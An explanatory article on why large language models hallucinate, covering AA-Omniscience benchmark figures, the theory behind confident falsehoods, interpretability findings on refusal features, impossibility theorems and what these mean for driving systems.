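# Hallucination in large language models and whether fine-tuning can make them reliable enough for driving

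## What is a hallucination, and how often do current models produce one?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. People use these models to answer questions, write software and summarise documents, and developers have begun to build them into cars and robots. The models sometimes produce a false statement in the same fluent, assured wording as a true one. This well-known defect is usually called hallucination, which means a plausible but false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact.

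Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the public library in a small town opened. The model's training data contained almost nothing about that library, but the chatbot answers 1911 and names a mill owner who paid for the building. The library actually opened in 1926, and the mill owner never existed. Nothing in the answer's wording gives the reader a reason to doubt it. The gap in the data would have done no harm if the chatbot had answered "I don't know" or if the user had asked for a short story.

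A developer might use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input, to describe what a car's cameras show. If the model reports a pedestrian stepping off the kerb when the crossing is empty, a car that acts on the report brakes hard for no reason, and the driver behind may not stop in time. A report that the crossing is clear when a child is standing on it is also a false statement presented as fact, and the result is worse. The car has a second or so to act, which is too little time for someone to check the report as they could check the library's date.

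Whether further training can make hallucinations rarer is a separate question from whether it can eliminate them. A vehicle might also be safe even if one of its parts still hallucinates, provided that other parts catch the errors in time. People often treat reduction, elimination and vehicle safety as a single question, which causes much of the disagreement over whether anyone has "solved" hallucination.

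### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the input

The library answer is false because it does not match the world. A model can also contradict material that the user has supplied, for example by giving a notice period of two months when summarizing a lease that sets three. Researchers often call the first kind of mistake a factuality error and the second a faithfulness error. A user can catch the wrong notice period by checking the lease, but needs a source from outside the conversation to catch the wrong opening date.

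An output can also be faithful to its source but false, as when an accurate summary of an outdated document repeats the document's mistakes. The same can happen with a camera image. If a bus carries a life-size advertisement of a woman walking, a model that reports a pedestrian there describes the image fairly well but is wrong about the street. The phantom pedestrian on the empty crossing is a clearer case of hallucination, because there was no pedestrian in the image or on the street.

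Most of what a driving model outputs concerns the scene in front of the cameras, so errors about that input matter a great deal. The widely reported hallucination scores for chatbots mostly come from general-knowledge questions, with no document or picture to check the answers against. Even a good score therefore has limited relevance to driving.

### Training, abstention and calibration

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions gradually closer to the data. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a pretrained model's weights.

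Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example inputs paired with the desired outputs. For a chatbot, a pair might be a question and a good answer. For a car, it might be a few seconds of camera video and the path a careful driver took. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result therefore depends heavily on the scoring. Some methods improve a model without changing its weights, so they are not fine-tuning. The best known is retrieval, which fetches documents while the model is answering so that it can base its answer on them.

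A model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions or situations in which the model does answer. More abstention means lower coverage, and this tradeoff makes many published figures hard to interpret. A model that answers only the easiest tenth of questions can be right nearly every time but be of little use for the other nine tenths.

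A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and about 20% are still wrong. Developers can use a reliable confidence figure to reduce errors by having the system abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 95%. The system then gives fewer false answers, but also answers fewer questions.

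### What AA-Omniscience counts

One widely reported set of hallucination figures comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of the firms that make them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark for factual recall. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, business and software engineering. A language-model agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

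The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, models answer each question once, in their own words and without tools such as web search, so they can rely only on what they learned in training. The company explains in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that it removed saturated questions, which no longer separate good models from weaker ones, and that most models score lower as a result. Some of the questions are public, so developers could train on them, but there is little sign of that so far. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average.

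Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, formerly called the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The subtraction is meant to discourage guessing. Most tests give a wrong answer and a blank the same zero, which, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, gives models and their makers an incentive to attempt every question.

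The hallucination rate has its own formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 11% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 11% of those questions and abstained or answered in part on the rest, not that 11% of all its answers were false. Other tests define hallucination differently, so their percentages should not be compared directly with these.

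On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Opus 5.5 reached 66%. These standings predate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released later that month, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts first on the company's general Intelligence Index.

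Journalists have confused the lists. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but its hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's.

### From the rate to wrong answers per question

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model will probably want a plainer number: out of a hundred questions, how many false answers come back? Write *A* for accuracy, *H* for the hallucination rate and *W* for the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The questions not answered correctly make up 1 − *A* of the total, and *H* is the fraction of those that received a wrong answer, so

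*W* = *H* × (1 − *A*)

The net score, written as a fraction *N*, is *A* − *W*. Putting the first equation into the second and solving for accuracy gives

*A* = (*N* + *H*) ÷ (1 + *H*)

which is handy when a leaderboard shows the net score and the hallucination rate but not the accuracy. That is Carbon's situation. With *N* = 0.54 and *H* = 0.11, its accuracy comes to 0.65 ÷ 1.11, or about 59%, and its wrong answers to 0.11 × 0.41, a little under 5 per hundred questions. The remaining 37 or so are abstentions and partial answers.

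The published figures for Fable 5.1 are its accuracy (68%) and its net score (46), both at its highest reasoning setting. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. The model failed to answer 32 in a hundred correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22 ÷ 32, or 69%.

Estimating how often Opus 5.5 answers wrongly requires a small assumption, because its net score of 48 is from the highest setting, Max, while its 66% accuracy is from a neighbouring one, Xhigh. Fable 5.1's accuracy differs by one point between those two settings. If the same is true of Opus 5.5, it answers 17 or 18 questions in a hundred wrongly, which is about half of the questions it doesn't get right.

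Argon's accuracy does not appear among the top results listed, but its rank lets us estimate an upper limit. Its net score is at most 46, because a higher score would have put it in third place, ahead of Fable 5.1. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is therefore at most about 48%. Near that limit, Argon would give about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions and leave about half without a full answer. If its accuracy is lower, it gives slightly more wrong answers, but never more than 4 per hundred.

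The table compares the four. Artificial Analysis published the rates of 4% and 11% and the accuracy of 68%, and the other entries come from the arithmetic above.

| Model (setting) | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most about 48 | about 2, at most 4 | about 50 or more | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |
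| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | about 65 | 17 or 18 | about 17 | about 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

Over the full 3,000 questions, Carbon would return about 140 false answers and Fable 5.1 about 660, but Fable 5.1 would also return roughly 280 more correct ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. The net score treats the two as equal. On these figures, Fable 5.1 beats Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon overtakes Carbon once the harm is about four times the good, or more than that if Argon's accuracy is well below its cap. The company's own Intelligence Index uses a different weighting, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the absence of hallucination.

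For driving, the penalty for a false answer should clearly be high, which seems to favour a model like Argon. But the calculation assigns no penalty to abstaining. This is reasonable for a question about tax law but doubtful for a vehicle in moving traffic, where lacking a full answer in half the situations would itself be serious.

### How a tiny model can have the lowest rate

As of 5 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark. The model has about one billion weights, which makes it small enough for a phone. The next-lowest rate was 12%.

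The formula makes the result less surprising. A model that answers 5 questions in a hundred correctly, answers 1 wrongly and abstains on the other 94 has a hallucination rate of 1 ÷ 95, or about 1%. The five correct answers are only illustrative, because MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy does not appear among the leading figures, but something similar must be happening. Small models hold fewer facts, as Artificial Analysis noted at the launch, and the best accuracy of any model that September was 67%. A model that holds few facts can keep its false answers this rare only by seldom answering. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth at the launch in November 2025, when all but three models scored below zero.

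The opposite case is Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that it tested as the most accurate model available but had a hallucination rate of 91%. It answered a great many questions correctly, and when it could not, it almost always gave an answer anyway. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it lacks the right answer, so 91% is not the share of all its answers that were false, and MiniCPM5-1B's 1% does not show that it knows a lot. Estimating how often a model will say something false also requires its accuracy.

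### The claim that models no longer hallucinate

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. Tom's Hardware reported his November 2024 estimate under the headline *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. In a CNBC interview that IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026) dates to 6 February 2026, he said, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating" (quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*).

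Huang put it more mildly the following month. An essay on Nvidia's website includes the sentence "Hallucinations dropped." In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said of generative AI that "it hallucinated a lot and so we had to ground it". Grounding means basing answers on something more reliable than what sounds likely, and he named reasoning, reflection, retrieval and search as the ways to do it.

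The Decoder called the CNBC remark false, but allowed that Huang may have meant "significantly less". It also said that Nvidia profits when its customers believe in the technology, and that those customers' share prices had just fallen over their spending plans. The Artificial Analysis benchmark is better evidence than Nvidia's motive. In April 2026, two months after the interview, the lowest hallucination rate it listed was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20, and the highest accuracy was 57%. Taken literally, Huang's claim was false when he made it and still false in November, when even Argon gave wrong answers.

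Good evidence supports the milder claim. When the benchmark began in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and the lowest hallucination rate was 26% or 28% (the launch post gives both figures). Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which added that hallucination rates remained high. A year after the launch, the top score was 54, on a question set from which the company had removed easy material. The leading models now recall more and decline to answer more often when they would be wrong. The scores don't show how much of this improvement comes from fine-tuning, because each new model also differs from the last in size and pretraining.

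Tom's Hardware interpreted the 54 more critically, as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. That is a fair description of their recall, but most of Carbon's shortfall comes from missing knowledge rather than false answers. Of the 46 points separating it from a perfect score, about 37 are for questions it did not answer in full. Only about 9 are for false answers, each of which forfeits one point and subtracts another.

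None of these figures is the error rate of a chatbot in daily use. Artificial Analysis picks difficult questions and forbids web search, whereas most people ask easier questions and many chatbots can look up the answers. Longer conversations also introduce other errors, which tests such as HalluHard are meant to measure. AA-Omniscience also doesn't test whether a model can recognize what is standing at a crossing, as driving requires.

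The Decoder also argued that no one can patch hallucination away, because language models work by computing probabilities and hallucination is a by-product of that. It added that models could not yet reliably flag how confident they are. Argon's 4% weakens that last complaint, at least for questions of recall, because the model avoided giving a wrong answer on nearly all the questions it did not get right. A falling rate does not settle whether training could, in principle, eliminate the remaining few per cent.

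## Why does training produce confident falsehoods?

Language models repeat some falsehoods from their training text, but removing those falsehoods would not solve the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued mathematically that even a model pretrained only on true statements would be expected to make some things up. They also argued that the usual tests discourage developers from correcting this afterwards. Three of the four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

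### From judging statements to generating them

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so one can use it to judge statements by accepting those above a chosen probability threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a list in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore true, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A model that often misjudges the list will also generate falsehoods, because it draws the statements it generates from the same probabilities.

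To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a distribution *p*, which gives every error a probability of zero, and the pretrained model has its own distribution *q*. The error rate, err, is the total probability that *q* gives to E, or in other words the chance that a generated statement is false. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of the half-true, half-false list that the model misjudges when the threshold is 1/|E|. The theorem is

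err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. If A is the set of all statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, δ is the absolute difference between *q*(A), how often the model generates a statement in A, and *p*(A), how often the training distribution does.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, gives the short proof in full. Suppose the classifier accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test list, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, because it passed the threshold. Its share of the model's output is therefore at least twice its share of the list, which accounts for the 2 in the formula.

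Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up a fraction *r* of the training distribution, and therefore *r*/2 of the list. If δ is small, about the same fraction *r* of the model's output also lies below the threshold. There are only |V| true statements, and each of those below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for very little of that output, and nearly all of it must be false.

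Birthdays make a good example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier accepts no false dates but rejects one true date in five, it misjudges a fifth of half the list, so err_iiv is 0.10. The bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − δ, or about 0.197 − δ. With a small δ, the model must give a wrong date nearly 20% of the time. (Counting "I don't know" as a second valid response for each person changes 1/364 to 2/364 and lowers the figure to about 0.195.)

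The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it might spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. That makes err_iiv one half and δ zero, so the bound is 99.73%. The model's actual chance of naming a wrong date is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

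### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem would be false without δ, because some models never hallucinate. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, works through the case of a model that always answers "I don't know". This model makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because it always produces a sentence that is rare in the training text. A model that only repeated its training sample would also make no errors. Its δ would be the share of the training distribution missing from the sample, which the model would never generate.

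Pretraining works against both of these models. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *q*(*x*) over the training text and is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Imagine multiplying the probability of every statement in A by 1 + α and then rescaling so that all the probabilities again sum to one. Horokh and Rizzo show that the loss changes by

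log(1 + α·*q*(A)) − *p*(A)·log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this expression is *q*(A) − *p*(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss. Pretraining works to reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should finish pretraining with a small δ.

This is a weak requirement. It is like checking whether it rained as often as a forecaster predicted on days when the forecast was above one particular threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability would pass, even though it couldn't tell true statements from false ones. Pretrained models often do better. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

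The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect errors from the pretrained model, but it leaves room for later training to reduce them. Fine-tuning can make δ large, for instance by teaching the model to say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, and the bound then allows a low error rate. Vempala said in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Other researchers have offered proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but under different assumptions.

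### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters only where the model will inevitably misjudge many statements. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to judge them in sentences it has never seen. But a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and the opening date of a small-town library is similarly arbitrary, so a model cannot work out either date if it did not see it in training.

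*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already derived a minimum hallucination rate for arbitrary facts like these, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and to models that can abstain. After pretraining, the rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in training appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

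The facts a model has seen help predict how often it will be wrong. The prediction uses an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies and 50 are the only ones of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has about a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text missed. The model could remember every birthday it saw once and still be wrong about the missing ones.

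The exact statement subtracts a few terms. For *N* training examples and a once-seen share sr, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. With 20% of facts seen once and 100 million examples, the minimum for birthdays is about 0.18 − δ. With one million it is under 0.08 − δ, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the once-seen share, so the estimate is not far too low. All of this assumes that each question has a single correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.

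The pattern matches everyday experience with the models. They rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because both appear many times in the training text. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The *Nature* version cites a 2026 experimental study by Miao and Kearns as largely corroborating the link between hallucination, facts that appear only once in the training text, and calibration.

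### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the answer, and developers do train for this. Kalai and colleagues think progress is slow because the usual scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A random guess at a birthday, for example, averages 1/365 of a point. *AA-Omniscience* penalizes wrong answers enough that a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong.

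Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its grading scale could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the problem by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models are o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5. The *Nature* paper repeats the comparison and adds a run in which the instructions told the models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earned credit. Both models date from 2025, so the figures illustrate the incentive rather than the current state of the art.

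| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Small GPT-5, new run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, new run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Small GPT-5, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the small GPT-5 but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Under Artificial Analysis's formula for hallucination rate, the small GPT-5 would score 33% and o4-mini 99%.

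When instructed to guess, the small GPT-5 almost stopped abstaining, as the last two rows show. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. It now ranks above o4-mini by accuracy, even though only about one in eleven of its extra answers was right.

Tests influence hallucinations through developers, who choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. The tests themselves don't change a model's weights, and OpenAI acknowledges in its post that they don't directly cause hallucinations. To show how scores could affect developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple fix on four leading models. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would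 reject the fix. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error, all four models scored better with the fix.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence of how much hallucination it causes, because the experiment varied the instructions and the scoring but not the training. Some developers have also resisted the incentive, since a model like Gemini 4 Argon abstains so often that it must give up some lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for errors in each question.

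### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

The statistical account explains why a model may have no basis for an answer, but not what happens inside the network when it answers anyway. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, investigated this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features. One feature was active for known entities of any type, such as LeBron James, and another for made-up names such as "Wilson Brown".

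Artificially strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The results were similar but less pronounced in two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features using the pretrained version of Gemma, before any chat training. This suggests that fine-tuning connected an existing recognition signal to the decision to decline.

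Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it continued with pickleball. When they put this to the model as a user's question, it apologized and replied that it could not find a record of him. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

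The mechanism can misfire when a familiar name weakens the model's refusal even though the model lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. In Karpathy's case, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

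Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

A later single-author preprint, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), suggests that refusal is not always the default. Kazei put 784 questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them mentioned a year. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events, even though it got about two thirds of those wrong. It seems to have declined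 in response to the date rather than to a gap in its knowledge.

Kazei could partly predict from Qwen's internal state, before the first word of the answer, whether it would decline or answer wrongly. The prediction beat one based on the question's wording by 7.4 percentage points, and by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was too small to distinguish from noise on these questions, although a similar test on two other question sets found a clear signal. Pushing Qwen's internal state towards refusal made it begin every response with a phrase typical of refusals, but it still went on to answer in about two thirds of them.

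He found no distinct feature for making things up in Qwen. A wrong answer looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer, with the fact missing. This fits Ferrando's finding that recognition affects refusal, but Qwen seems to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default. Differences in fine-tuning may explain this. An assured tone is also a poor guide to accuracy, since in this study Qwen gave the words of its correct answers an average probability of about 0.90 and those of its other responses about 0.86.

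### Objections to the statistical account

Invented references are hard to explain with the once-seen rule. Most papers appear in many places, such as personal websites, bibliographies and conference programmes, because authors and publishers advertise their work. Few titles should therefore be once-seen facts, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Nature* version, but reply that the rule gives only a minimum error rate and that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. The Karpathy case fits that reply, since the model combined his name and the paper's title wrongly even though both were familiar.

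In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model whose answer violates a condition stated in the prompt is missing knowledge, or has the information and draws the wrong inference. The once-seen rule covers only missing knowledge.

The general theorem also covers wrong inferences, which Kalai and colleagues class under "poor models". Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the prompt contained the word. The network receives text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Other causes they list include factual errors in the training data, questions unlike those in training (distribution shift) and problems too hard for any computer to solve in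 practice.

The theorem can accommodate so many causes partly because it specifies little about any of them. The misclassification rate is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so the inequality connects one fault in the model to another. Explaining a hallucination requires a separate reason why the model cannot tell true from false. The paper gives a strong reason for birthdays and a plausible one for letter counting, but its explanation of invented references is closer to a conjecture.

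### Which causes apply to camera images?

The theorem concerns examples and probabilities, so the examples do not have to be words. Kalai and colleagues allow for multimodal inputs and note in the *Nature* version that a sequence of tokens can represent an image. The prompt could be a camera frame and the response a description of it, in which case the theorem would apply to a vision-language model pretrained on accurate descriptions.

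The strength of the bound depends on the number of possible wrong answers. "Is there a pedestrian on the crossing?" has only one, so the threshold 1/|E| is 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the classifier rejects every answer and the bound falls to zero. A separate theorem in the paper covers questions with a fixed set of choices and no option to abstain. With two choices, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that design could achieve. If the design cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from a life-size advertisement, training will not remove the resulting errors.

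The once-seen rule mostly does not carry over to driving. OpenAI's post compares labelling photographs as cats or dogs, which a model can learn, with labelling them by the pet's birthday, which it cannot. Detecting a pedestrian is much more like telling cats from dogs, because people have a recognizable shape and a model can identify one it has never seen. Turing's estimator still applies to driving data in a limited way. If 1% of recorded situations are the only ones of their type, about 1% of future situations will probably be of a new type, but a driving model may handle many of those correctly because they resemble situations in its training data. Driving becomes more like the birthday task when the camera cannot see what matters, such as whether a child is standing behind a parked van.

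Poor models, distribution shift and wrong labels apply most directly to driving, since they are familiar causes of error in image recognition. The incentive to guess also applies wherever developers score a driving model on correct outputs and give it no credit for reporting that it is unsure. A model that must output a path for every camera frame may have no way to abstain.

There is less evidence on the familiar-name mechanism. Anthropic found features in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to pictures of a person or place as well as to the name. A familiar landmark in a photograph might therefore suppress a refusal as a familiar name does, but the finding is not a test of this. It also does not show that a similar signal is involved when a model reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing, where the mistake is about whether anyone is there rather than who they are.

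## Is hallucination mathematically unavoidable?

Several researchers have argued that no training method could eliminate hallucination. One argument concerns the limits of what computers can calculate, and another the limits of what anyone can learn about a language from examples. A third, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that small errors add up over a long output. Each is partly right, but none gives a minimum error rate for a particular job, such as driving on a particular set of roads.

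### A truth built to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a simplified "formal world" in which a ground-truth function *f* assigns each prompt exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on at least one prompt. Training may use any finite number of correct examples and take any finite time, so poor or scarce data cannot be the cause.

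The first theorem covers any set of models that a computer program could list one after another. For every such set, there is a computable ground truth on which all the models hallucinate, however long they train. Existing language models belong to such a set.

The proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of training, and list the prompts as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Then write each model's answers in a row and choose an *f* that contradicts the diagonal:

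| | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₀ | **yes** | no | no |
| *h*₁ | yes | **yes** | no |
| *h*₂ | no | yes | **no** |
| *f* | no | no | yes |

Each model *h*ᵢ in the list is wrong about *s*ᵢ. The ground-truth function *f* is computable because a program can find *f*(*s*ᵢ) by running *h*ᵢ on *s*ᵢ and changing its answer.

One wrong answer per model might not matter much, but a second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model. Its proof defines *f* so that *f*(*s*₁) differs from the outputs of both *h*₀ and *h*₁, *f*(*s*₂) differs from the outputs of the first three models, and so on. This needs more than two possible answers, which text provides. Each model is then wrong on every prompt from its own place in the list onwards.

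### What the theorem leaves open

The proof starts with any list of models and then constructs a possible truth that contradicts every model on the list. It does not show that the real world is such a truth. For any model, there is also a possible truth that agrees with all its outputs, and under that truth the model never errs.

Xu and colleagues give examples of real questions that are too hard for existing models. One is to list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps. At *n* = 50, the list has more than a quadrillion entries. Existing models cannot do this for every *n* because their computing time grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. If a model replied "that list is too long to write out", the reply would be true, but under the theorem it would count as a hallucination because it is not the output that *f* specifies.

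The proof also doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. The software in a pocket calculator or an anti-lock braking system computes a function too, so one could construct a truth that it fails to match. Engineers can still rely on it because it only has to do one particular job correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without external aids, such as a knowledge base or human control, cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. There may be good practical reasons for that caution, but it does not follow from the theorem. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database.

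### What abstention costs

A model can avoid all errors by never answering, so Imamura (2026) asks how many questions it could answer without ever being wrong, in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. The model may answer yes or no, or abstain, and only a wrong yes or no counts as a hallucination. If it could not abstain, some errors would follow from results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in the 1930s, which imply that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

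Imamura's example of a program that may abstain comes from formal arithmetic. It uses a consistent set of axioms strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. These axioms prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest undecided. No program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. If one could, its yes answers would form a computable set containing every provable statement and no refutable one, and logicians have long known that no such set exists. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute. Imamura claims only to explain the tradeoff between errors and coverage more clearly, not to add new mathematics.

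This obstacle disappears in domains where an algorithm can settle every question, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues list it among the hallucination-prone problems because the time needed to settle a statement grows enormously with its length, whereas Imamura allows unlimited time.

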